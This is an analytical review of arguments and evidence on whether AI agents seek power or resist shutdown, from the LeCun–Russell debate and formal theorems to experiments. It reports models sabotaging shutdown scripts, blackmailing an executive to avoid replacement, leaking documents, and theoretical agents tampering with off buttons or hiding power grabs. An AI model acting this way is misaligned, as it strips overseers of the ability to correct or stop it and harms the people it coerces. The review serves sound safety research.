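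### The coffee robot and the LeCun–Russell exchange

Stuart Russell presented a very small model of the argument in a public Facebook discussion with LeCun, Zador and others in 2019. The discussion followed an article by Zador and LeCun that Scientific American published on 26 September. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion.

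Russell's model is a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of an agent that chooses actions in a world governed partly by chance. In it, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is a small chance that a human will switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a shutdown is 1 per cent, pressing the button raises the robot's expected reward from 0.99 to 1, so the best policy includes pressing it. Russell emphasised that this requires no hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct.

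The mathematics is correct, but the result depends on the model assigning no value to the human and no penalty to pressing the button. With a penalty of even 0.02, the robot's best policy would be to leave the human alone.

LeCun and Zador disputed the model's relevance. LeCun said that once the robot has brought the coffee, its "self-preservation instinct disappears" and its owner can turn it off. He thought only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and compared this to building a car without brakes. Zador argued that attacking people is risky because they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. He added that a robot too powerful to be threatened by retaliation would have other ways to survive, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that changing the model didn't refute what he had said about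 the original one, and that a robot nobody can switch off should also be avoided.

Both sides made concessions. LeCun said that he had always understood the argument. He agreed that designing good objectives is hard, and that people must be able to update a machine's objectives because nobody can predict all the effects of fixed incentives. Zador agreed that making machines' goals match human values is an unsolved problem. Russell had earlier told *Vanity Fair* that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself. In the exchange, he limited the concern to systems that optimise a fixed, known objective, and proposed that people stop building systems that way.

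LeCun and Russell also drew opposite lessons from Facebook, where LeCun was chief AI scientist. The company had stopped using clicks as the objective for choosing what its users see. LeCun saw this as the ordinary correction of a mistake. Russell acknowledged that Facebook had been able to change the objective, but he thought the case proved that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong objective.

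The remaining disagreement was about the odds of someone accidentally building a very powerful machine with a bad objective that nobody could change. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, but that Russell would not accept the remaining risk. The later assessment *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* says that probably no one significantly changed their mind.

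LeCun argued that almost no AI system was autonomous. He said that developers trained systems in advance and the systems then did their tasks without regard to any objective, so they could not spontaneously depart from what they had learned. This argument has held up poorly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 pursued a task by a route nobody had assigned, although this doesn't prove that they had a fixed objective of the kind in Russell's model.

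### Survival for the sake of a task

If a machine values survival only as a means to completing a task, its survival matters only as much as it raises the chance of success. Suppose a robot has a 95 per cent chance of delivering a coffee. If nobody else would fetch it, shutting the robot down lowers the chance of delivery by 95 percentage points. If a second robot could take over with a 94 per cent chance of success, the loss is one point. After the delivery, the loss is zero. A human waiter's fear of death doesn't depend on whether someone else could deliver the coffee or whether he has already delivered it.

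*Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that it matters little whether a machine has a survival instinct or protects itself only to finish a task. A robot sent for coffee has to avoid being hit by a truck either way, and the danger to people comes from what a machine does to survive, whatever the reason. That is true while the task lasts. But the reason also determines when the behaviour will stop, which matters to an engineer who has to switch the machine off.

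Bostrom complicates LeCun's reply by pointing out that a machine with the modest goal of making 32 paper clips can never be completely certain that it has made them correctly. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure, and each inspection finds and fixes nine-tenths of any remaining errors. The first inspection raises its chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If inspections use nothing the machine values and it has no other goal, it will go on inspecting, and it will have a reason to keep running and acquire more equipment. If each inspection uses resources that the machine values as much as a 0.05-point gain in its chance of success, it will stop after two. So a limited task gives a machine little reason to survive only if the machine also takes into account the resources it would use by continuing, or treats "almost certainly done" as done.

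Real agents may also have several final goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that even if survival helps with one of an agent's goals, it may not serve the whole set. A robot might value both delivering coffee and obeying its owner. Ignoring her order to stop would help it deliver the coffee but violate the second goal, so its choice would depend on how much weight each goal had. LeCun had roughly this kind of safeguard in mind. It works only if the goal of obedience covers the situations that come up, including indirect ones such as the robot hiding from its owner to avoid hearing the order.

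### Whether a rational agent must keep its goal

The argument that a machine would try to survive in order to achieve its goal assumes that it will still have that goal later. Otherwise, the surviving machine would not keep working toward it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality alone guarantees that a machine will keep its goal. They argue against the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals because doing so makes it better at achieving them.

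They are concerned with means-rationality, which requires an agent to take the necessary means to its goals but doesn't require it to have any particular goals. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal unless she presses a button on the first day. If she doesn't press it, the wall remains unfinished, but on the second day she no longer has the goal of painting it, so she isn't neglecting any of her goals. They conclude that she is not irrational at any time.

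A critic in an online discussion of the paper answered that she makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows that her choice will prevent it. Southan and his co-authors reply that an agent may rationally set itself up to fail at a goal it won't have when the failure occurs.

The critic's argument is stronger if having a goal means caring how the future turns out. Someone who now wants a blue wall next week has a reason to oppose anything that would prevent it, including a change in her own wishes. The reply works better for an agent whose goals guide it only while it has them. Southan's claim is also narrower than the paper's title might suggest. He accepts that keeping a goal usually makes achieving it more likely, and he does not predict that machines will abandon their goals. He thinks AI systems may plausibly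 keep them for other reasons, for instance because people build systems that hold on to their values as humans often do.

In a mathematical analysis, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) found that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless to its original goal only if the agent anticipates the consequences of the change and judges the future by its current utility function.

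Suppose a machine can make 10 paper clips a day for ten days, and its goal awards one point per clip. After the first day, it can replace that goal with one that awards 1,000 points a day for doing nothing. If it judges the whole future by its present goal, keeping that goal yields 100 paper clips and replacing it yields 10, so the machine keeps its goal. If it instead adds up the points it will award itself each day, switching brings 10 + (9 × 1,000) = 9,010, so it switches. If it considers only the first day, it makes 10 paper clips either way and has no preference. Machines of all three kinds could be equally good at making paper clips, so we can't tell from a machine's skill whether it would protect its goal, which depends on how it evaluates the future.

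Omohundro himself had allowed for exceptions. An agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals and let others see it, to deter attacks. *Rational agents have universal drives* suggests that a very poor system might change its goals to promote a marketer's products in return for payment, if it would otherwise be shut down. People also change their final goals knowingly. Bostrom mentions someone who decides to have a child without particularly liking children, expecting to love the child for its own sake later.

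### What power is worth to a machine

Bostrom observes that when people accumulate far more wealth than they need, they do so largely for social reasons, such as status, mates, friends and influence. A machine might care about none of these and still find wealth useful. Even if it cared only about one small region of space, it could use matter from elsewhere to build computers that worked out how to manage the region better, or to build stronger defences around it. If advanced technology let the machine expand using few resources, even tiny benefits could make further expansion worthwhile.

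The same reasoning can make a machine hold back when expansion is difficult. Bostrom notes that an agent without such technology may find extra resources not worth the effort of acquiring them, and that powerful rivals complicate the analysis in ways nobody fully understands. The risk of retaliation, which Zador raises, can also be a reason to hold back.

Suppose a machine has a 90 per cent chance of filling an order for 1,000 paper clips. Seizing a second factory would raise this to 97 per cent if nobody intervened, but there is a 10 per cent risk that people would notice and shut the machine down before it made any. Its overall chance would then fall to about 87 per cent (0.9 × 97), so it should leave the factory alone. But if its goal is to make as many paper clips as possible, and the second factory would double its output, the same gamble yields 1.8 times as many on average. Resistance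 from others is therefore less reassuring when a machine has an open-ended goal, and even less so when it can hide its actions or overpower anyone who objects.

How much an agent would gain from survival, power or knowledge matters as much as whether it would gain at all. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes this point about keeping options open, which people and machines may both value, but not enough to cause a catastrophe for it.

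LeCun argued in the 2019 exchange that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones, and gave as evidence that orangutans don't try to dominate one another. But orangutans live mostly alone and may have little to gain from dominance, so we would also expect this if they sought power only as a means to other goals. Ambitious people are a better example, because they often keep seeking promotion after they have enough money for everything they want to do. A machine that sought power only as a means would stop when more power no longer helped, but if its goal were something like calculating the digits of pi, more power might always help.

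### The value of information without curiosity

Knowledge helps with most goals, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* that this does not mean every intelligent machine will be curious. In their view, capable machines will have a reason to seek useful information, but no general reason to enjoy discovery or value it for its own sake.

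The value of information to an agent is usually measured by how much better the agent can expect to do with it than without it. Suppose a prize worth 10 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Guessing is worth 5 on average. An agent that can look first will always choose correctly, so the information is worth 5. If looking costs 1, the agent ends up with 9, which is 4 more than guessing yields on average. If looking costs 6, the agent should guess, because looking would leave it with only 4.

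Once the agent knows where the prize is, another look can't improve its choice, so the information is worth nothing and paying 1 for it would reduce the total from 9 to 8. A curious agent might pay anyway, to find out what lies behind the losing door. For a person, this would not be a mistake, because people want to satisfy their curiosity. The calculation treats knowledge purely as a means, and Bostrom warns that it fails for an agent that values knowledge for its own sake.

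Curiosity leads people to discoveries whose benefits nobody could have calculated, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine could make such discoveries without it. They imagine someone who digs in an odd-looking patch of earth on a whim and finds treasure. A machine could notice that such investigations sometimes pay off and adopt a policy of making them. If one odd patch in a hundred hides something worth 500, digging is worth 5 on average, so a machine that can dig for 3 should do so even though most patches are empty. It could also revise this policy faster than evolution can revise an instinct. Human curiosity often misses what is useful. For example, many students enjoy stories about Thor's thunderbolts but are bored by the physics of lightning, which is far more practical.

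A machine also would not necessarily want to acquire curiosity just because curiosity is pleasant. Yudkowsky and Soares compare acquiring it for that reason to taking a drug that makes people delighted whenever they open a car door. People open car doors to go somewhere, and the delight might only tempt them to stand opening and closing the door.

They give a similar account of boredom. A machine needs to try new things, but it can decide when by weighing the benefit of learning more (exploration) against the benefit of using what it already knows (exploitation). Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 6, while an untried lever is equally likely to give 10 every time or nothing every time. With ten pulls left, always using the familiar lever brings 60. Trying the new one first brings 100 if it is good and 54 if it isn't, since the machine can use the familiar lever for the other nine pulls.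 The average is 77, so exploring is better. With one pull left, the new lever is worth 5 on average and the familiar one 6, so the machine should stop exploring, although a bored person might well try the new lever anyway.

These examples show that a machine can investigate without delight. Yudkowsky and Soares also think a superintelligence would most likely investigate by pure calculation, which is more speculative. Estimating the value of every possible observation takes time, and a general interest in unfamiliar things might be a quicker guide. They would expect a sufficiently capable machine to replace such a rough guide with something better. But they acknowledge that language models may come to pursue some useful strategies as final goals, as humans did, and a model with that history might spend resources on the second look.

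## Theorems about when agents seek power or avoid shutdown

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that survival and resources would help with a wide range of goals. They didn't work out how wide the range was, or how confidently we could predict that a machine with an unknown goal would resist shutdown. Several researchers have since tried to prove such results in simple mathematical models. A proof shows that its conclusion follows from its assumptions, so the disputes are now about the assumptions, especially what it means to say that "most" goals favour staying on.

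### Four outcomes and a vote

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use a Markov decision process, the same kind of model as in Russell's coffee example. The world is always in one of a finite number of states, and a reward function gives every state a number. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible over time. Turner and colleagues keep the layout of the world fixed and ask which actions are best as the reward function varies.

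Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and choose one of three other outcomes, and all four are permanent. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw a reward for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so an agent that cares only about the long run will stay on in three draws out of four. With 1,000 outcomes besides shutdown, shutting down would be best in only one draw out of 1,001.

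The agent avoids shutdown in most draws because its first decision is between shutdown and the other three outcomes together, not because of anything particular to shutdown. Outcome A, like shutdown, is best in only one draw out of four.

The result also depends on the agent's patience. Suppose an agent that stays on must pass through a waiting room, which has its own random reward, before it reaches A, B or C. An agent that cared only about the next moment would compare shutdown with the waiting room alone, and would choose shutdown half the time. Turner and colleagues' main result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, so a short wait makes no difference to them.

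They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it with the formula

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in state s, and V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect if it starts there. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The average is over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a reward one step later relative to the same reward now, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If all rewards between 0 and 1 are equally likely, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward. A state from which the agent can choose A, B or C has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random rewards.

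This definition of power doesn't by itself imply that optimal agents seek it. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, a state with a power of 3/4 gives access to three final outcomes, and a state with a power of 2/3 gives more direct access to two of the same three. Heading for the more powerful state is best only when the best outcome is the one the direct route misses, which happens in one draw out of three; otherwise the direct route reaches the best outcome sooner.

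In these theorems, "most reward functions" means most of the ways to reassign any given reward function's values among the outcomes. Suppose a reward function gives 10 for shutdown and 6, 3 and 1 for A, B and C, which an agent can reach only by staying on. Of the 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four outcomes, six give the 10 to shutdown and 18 give it to an outcome that requires staying on, so most favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove that, in much larger worlds too, most reward functions favour one choice over another if the long-run possibilities it leaves open include a relabelled copy of those that the other leaves open. In Pac-Man, for instance, a player who dies is stuck on one final screen, while a player who stays alive has thousands of long-run possibilities. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most have nothing to do with the game's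 score.

The theorem counts every arrangement of rewards equally, however unlikely anyone is to build an agent with that goal. Suppose developers want a machine that will shut down, and nine times out of ten they succeed in making shutdown its most rewarding outcome. The rest of the time, the four rewards are random as before. Staying on is now best in 0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5 per cent of cases, instead of 75 per cent. The theorem is still true because it also counts three imaginary teams of developers who succeed just as often in promoting A, B or C. Their machines would stay on 97.5 per cent of the time, so staying on is usually best for three of the four teams' machines.

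Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some arrangements may be likelier than others, and they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that finding one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard. The theorem can't show how hard, since it doesn't model how designers choose reward functions.

### What random goals predict

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent has random desires, and asks whether rationality alone makes any of its choices predictable. He counts an act as a convergent means if the agent has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it from n available acts. Even by this low standard, he finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. He does find biases towards keeping the agent's present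 desires, towards acts that leave less to chance, and towards acts that give the agent more choices later.

The four-outcome example shows how survival differs from having more choices. Suppose Sia can stay on but has no control over whether she ends up in A, B or C, which are equally likely. Staying on is then worth the average of three random rewards, and shutdown is worth a single one. If rewards are distributed symmetrically around their mean, she will prefer staying on in only half the draws. The earlier figure was three-quarters because she could choose among the three outcomes after staying on. A machine that expects to have no control over its future therefore has much less reason to stay on than one that expects to be in charge.

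The bias against chance can be small. Suppose Sia has three options, two with definite outcomes and one that depends on a coin toss between two other outcomes. If her desires follow a bell curve, the coin toss is best about 30 per cent of the time and each definite outcome about 35 per cent. The average of two random rewards tends to be nearer the middle than a single reward, so it comes first (or last) less often. This bias can also conflict with the one towards later choices, because a path with many choices ahead is less predictable. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an online draft, Gallow writes that he has no idea which bias is stronger in a particular decision.

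Gallow also distinguishes the value of having something from the value of pursuing it. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he might fail. One could object that a superintelligence would find wealth much easier to acquire. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that Sia's costs are low is assuming something about her desires. This is a good reply about costs, but the chance of failure also depends on ability, and greater intelligence could reduce that chance regardless of what she wants.

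One of his own assumptions is also doubtful, namely that how much Sia values one outcome is independent of how much she values any other. Most agents value similar outcomes similarly. If A, B and C are red, green and blue paper clips and Sia doesn't care about colour, all three have the same reward, and staying on is best in only half the draws. Anyone who argues by counting outcomes has to decide which ones differ enough to count separately.

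### Positions that power cannot rank

Turner and colleagues assume that an agent collects rewards as it moves from state to state. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses a more general model, in which the agent can value final outcomes in any way and picks the option with the best result on average. Tarsney assumes only that no outcome is favored before we know the agent's goal, that any pattern of preferences is possible, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes.

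If one position gives an agent all the options of another and more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose it. If a resource such as money or energy really would help with every goal, the agent is almost certain to prefer having it. Tarsney thinks survival roughly fits the first case, because an agent that stays on can usually get the same result as being off by doing nothing.

But most real choices give an agent some abilities at the expense of others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict these choices without more information about the agent's goals. In a version of his example with four outcomes, a veto lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the others. An easily pleased agent values one outcome at 0 and the rest at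 1, while a hard-to-please agent values one at 1 and the rest at 0. The table gives each agent's average result with a veto, a boost, and absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty.

| Agent | Veto | Boost | Absolute power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Hard to please | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 |

The easily pleased agent should take the veto, and the other agent should take the boost. Someone who knew nothing about an agent's goal could not predict its choice from which position is more powerful.

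No agent can do better than absolute power, so Tarsney expects predictions to be more reliable for AI systems that have a good chance of getting it or coming close. The table implies that if failure leads to an outcome worth 0, a hard-to-please agent that holds the boost should accept any risk of failure below 50 per cent to try for absolute power. An easily pleased agent that holds the veto should accept no risk, because it already has everything it wants. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything near absolute power.

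An agent can gain power in his sense without reducing anyone else's. He imagines a group ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it. Everyone has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't give way, an agent that gains power must take at least some from the others.

Tarsney points out that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about, though he doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals. So a weak bias in Gallow's sense is not reassuring without evidence that developers can do much better than drawing goals at random.

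### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* separates three claims that writers on AI risk often conflate. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would pursue power. The strongest is that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Anyone who argues from the weakest claim to the strongest has to show that machines would lack such competing concerns or give them too little weight.

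He argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems don't show that much. An agent with more power in their sense is better placed to achieve its goals, but those goals might be benign, such as saving whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it. Even an agent that likes to keep its options open might have a reason to leave people in charge of their own affairs because, as Gallow argues, disempowering them could remove options that depend on dealing with other agents.

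Thorstad also objects that the counting argument can be made to favor shutdown. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. In one state it counts sheep, in another goats, and so on. If Dreamland has 300 states and the outside world still offers only A, B and C, the best outcome lies in Dreamland in 300 draws out of 303. By the same reasoning, most agents should now choose to go there, which would be an easy solution to the shutdown problem. The natural reply is that an intelligent agent would see that counting sheep and counting goats are much the same, but then the number of states can't be what matters.

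A defender could plausibly reply that the real world offers far more outcomes that differ in ways an agent might care about than any Dreamland could. This saves part of the argument, but it relies on a judgement about what future machines will care about instead of a count that anyone can check. The theorem had seemed to make that judgement unnecessary.

Thorstad's most general objection is that we learn little about what an agent will do, or even what it could easily have done, by rearranging its values. Someone who helps an old woman across the street could instead rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of that person's values would favour one of the crimes, but this doesn't mean that the person is likely to commit one or could easily have done so, because upbringing and experience made the decent values much more likely than the others. Thorstad expects training to have a similar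 effect on an advanced AI system. How similar the effect would be is an empirical question, and he offers only limited evidence, such as a chatbot's refusal, in conversation, to give everyone tumours in order to speed up cancer research. This doesn't establish what an agent with real laboratories would do.

Thorstad's standard may also be higher than necessary. He asks whether a wide range of agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, but Joseph Carlsmith's version of the risk argument, which Thorstad sets out, requires only that some misaligned systems do so. If companies deployed thousands of different agents, it could be enough for one in a thousand to have this tendency, provided that agent could overcome the rest of the world.

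### A button and a request

*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, another of Thorstad's papers, examines a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent with an off button. The agent can leave the button alone or make someone more or less likely to press it. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares only about results, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Under his assumptions, the agent will try to prevent a shutdown if it expects better results from staying on, and try to cause one if it expects better results from being off.

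Suppose an agent values staying on at 8 and being off at 5, and there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will press its shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected value is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1. If it can reduce the chance to 10 per cent, its expected value rises to 7.7, so it interferes. Only an agent that valued the two outcomes equally would have no reason to touch the button.

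Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog drops something disgusting when told to, but would have eaten it if he had said nothing. A request can change an agent's choice because the agent may care about doing what people ask, which makes staying on against a request worse than staying on when nobody has asked it to shut down. The agent may also treat the request as evidence that something is going wrong. If the engineer's warning lowers the value of staying on from 8 to 2, preventing the shutdown is worth 2.3, leaving the button alone is worth 2.9, and raising the chance of a shutdown to 90 per cent is worth 4.7. The agent, which previously guarded its button, should therefore now make a shutdown more likely.

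This answer assumes that the agent cares about the engineer's wishes or about the harm the engineer warns of. An agent that cared only about paper clips would learn from the warning that the engineer opposed it. Thorstad accepts that such assumptions matter, and argues that people who expect a catastrophe need to defend their own.

One proposed remedy is to make the agent neutral about how long it runs. Building on Thornley's work, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid, where the agent could extend a game by moving onto a button. They rewarded the agents for collecting coins efficiently whatever the game's length, and for being equally likely to bring about short and long games. The training worked, but Thorstad points out that a neutral agent can collect fewer coins. If a short game yields one coin and a long one yields 100, a neutral agent averages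 50.5, while an ordinary agent would extend every game and get 100. He thinks developers should find out how serious resistance to shutdown is before they accept that loss.

### The off-switch game

In 2017 Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues analysed the off-switch game, a model of Russell's alternative to machines with fixed, known objectives. In the game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how good it would be for a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human allow it or switch the robot off.

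Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. A human who knows which value it has will allow the action only if it is good.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Letting the human decide is worth 6, while disabling the off switch amounts to acting at once, which is worth only 2. A robot that wants what is best for the human therefore has a reason to leave the switch working. The extra 4 is the value of the human's information, and that value can't be negative if the act of deciding loses nothing and the human never errs.

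The result depends on several assumptions. The robot's goal has to depend on what the human values. If its final goal were to make paper clips, the human's veto could only get in its way. The robot also has to be uncertain whether the action is good, since a robot that already knew it was good would gain nothing by asking. The human has to know whether the action is good and make the right decision, and consulting the human must not reduce the payoff much. If waiting for an answer reduced the payoff by 5, letting the human decide would be worth only 1, and the robot should act without asking.

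Human error weakens the result gradually. If the human makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 5. At 40 per cent it is worth 2, the same as acting without deferring. With these payoffs, the robot should defer only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that was 99 per cent sure the action was good would overrule a human who was wrong 2 per cent of the time. As a machine learned more about what people want, it would have less reason to let them switch it off, and a machine that was wrongly confident would lose that reason too early.

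The off-switch game doesn't contradict Turner and colleagues' theorems. Both involve machines that choose optimally, but the robot in the game is designed to treat a human's decision as evidence about its own goal, whereas the agent in the theorems maximises a reward function it can't learn about from that decision.

### From optimal agents to trained systems

All these results describe agents that choose the best action according to some goal, and trained systems rarely do that. Turner and colleagues point out that in most real tasks the agent also can't observe everything about its environment, which their model doesn't allow for. They expect their main conclusions to carry over, because researchers are trying to make learned behaviour closer to optimal, but they say they have not proved that superintelligent machines will seek power.

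An agent's limits can change which position gives it more power. Turner and colleagues remark that there is a policy in which you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. They describe an agent that can go left, where it can reach two outcomes, or right, where it can reach three. Two of the outcomes on the right each require finding one action among an astronomical number. An optimal agent has more power on the right. An agent that learned by trial and error has probably found only one outcome there, so it has more usable power on the left. A theorem about optimal agents could therefore predict the wrong direction for a real one.

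In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to extend the theory to trained agents. They assume that training teaches an agent to behave optimally in the situations it has met, and that it is equally likely to have learned any reward function consistent with that behaviour. The agent then faces a new situation in which it can shut down. If it is patient enough, then for every reward function it might have learned that favours shutdown, swapping two rewards gives an equally likely one that favours some state it can keep returning to. If there are three such states, its chance of shutting down is at most about one in four, as in the four-outcome example.

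Their conclusion depends on the assumption that training has no bearing on what a system does in new situations. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* compares this to supposing that someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is as likely as not to steal an albino snake. Current AI systems apply what they learned to unfamiliar cases, although imperfectly, so Thorstad is right to reject the idea that all goals are equally likely in them. But that doesn't establish which goals are more likely. If a system's training included few shutdown requests, lessons from other situations might lead it to comply with one, or to treat it as an obstacle to finishing the task.

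The theorems are more useful for suggesting what to vary in an experiment than for predicting what a particular system will do. Besides finishing the task or offering a successor, as in the warehouse example, an experimenter could reduce the influence the system would have if it stayed on, or tell it that staying on would cause harm it aims to avoid. If the system resists shutdown only as a means to a goal, its resistance should weaken in both cases.

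## Experiments on whether language models act to preserve themselves

If a system resists shutdown only as a means to finishing a task, it should stop resisting once the task is done. Researchers can check this in language models by running the same situation thousands of times and changing one detail at a time. They can also read the reasoning that many models write before acting, although it doesn't always reflect what produced the action.

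### A shutdown halfway through a task

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models maths problems to solve on a simulated computer. Partway through, the model received a notice that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. OpenAI's o3 did this frequently, sometimes even after Palisade had warned it that such a notice might appear and told it to comply. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), Palisade's tests eventually covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, and resistance reached 97 per cent despite explicit instructions not to interfere.

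The models had to finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and the instructions didn't rank one above the other. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) tested whether this conflict was the cause. They built a similar environment at Google DeepMind and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions.

| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
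|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown notice may come, with an order to comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing the shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the notice arriving after the problems are finished | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, including harmless steps such as trying to hand in the answers early. Gemini therefore did not necessarily sabotage the 93 per cent of runs counted as failures. With the clear statement, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

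The last two rows of the table are the most informative, because a model with a strong survival drive should resist most when it faces being wiped, and should still resist after finishing its work. Gemini did neither. In a third of the failures under the original instructions, it wrote that the notice might be part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda compare this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. Many players would assume the real puzzle was to get the key anyway.

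Palisade also tried clearer instructions and found that resistance fell but did not disappear. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's wording in their own environment and found that it worked less well than their own wording. They conclude that behaviour in this set-up depends too much on wording to reveal much about self-preservation. The models could still have a mild preference for staying on, outweighed by a stronger preference for following instructions.

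A commenter on their post objected that instrumental convergence predicts this result, since the models had a task and the shutdown would have stopped them from completing it. Developers can forbid one undesirable shortcut in the instructions, but they can't list them all. One of the investigators replied that a model that resists shutdown to finish its current task is much easier to control than one that has acquired a lasting tendency to resist through training. Both accept that the resistance was a means to an end. The commenter is right that such resistance can be dangerous. An order to allow a shutdown is fairly clear, yet Gemini failed to comply at once in 16 per cent of runs.

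### Replacement with and without a conflict of goals

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, from June 2025, tested 16 models from several developers by putting them in charge of e-mail at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive would replace it later that day and that he was having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In another, it could leak confidential documents to a rival company.

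The researchers varied two possible motives separately. Some versions included a plan to replace the model, and some gave the model a goal, usually to serve American interests, that conflicted with the company's new direction. The table shows, for each of five of the models, the share of 100 runs in which it took the harmful action.

| Model | Blackmail, both motives | Blackmail, replacement only | Leak, goal conflict only |
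|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |

When neither motive was present, none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone, and there was one leak. In the goal-conflict column, the scenario guaranteed that the model would stay in service whatever it did, so self-preservation can't explain the leaks there. Claude Opus 4 leaked documents under each of eight goals. The rate ranged from 2 per cent of runs, when its goal put ethical principles first, to 84 per cent, when its goal was to promote individual autonomy.

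GPT-4.1 never resorted to blackmail when replacement was the only motive, so it behaved as if survival mattered only as a means to its goal. Claude Opus 4's resistance is harder to explain this way. In the replacement-only version, it had no assigned goal, and an e-mail stated that its successor had the same priorities and performed better, so resisting would not obviously have helped with any task.

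Some models reasoned that they had served the company well, so removing them must be a mistake. Others didn't believe the e-mail's description of the successor, or distrusted the executive because of his affair. A few asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspects a mixture of causes and says it is unclear how much of the behaviour came from an inherent desire for self-preservation.

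The high rates are also partly a result of the experiment's design. The researchers repeatedly rewrote the scenarios to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and made milder options, such as appealing to the board, look hopeless. The rates therefore show that the behaviour is possible, but provide almost no evidence of how often it would occur in an ordinary office. E-mails revealing a planned replacement, a secret affair and a deadline a few hours away also resemble the plot of a thriller, and a language model might simply continue the story.

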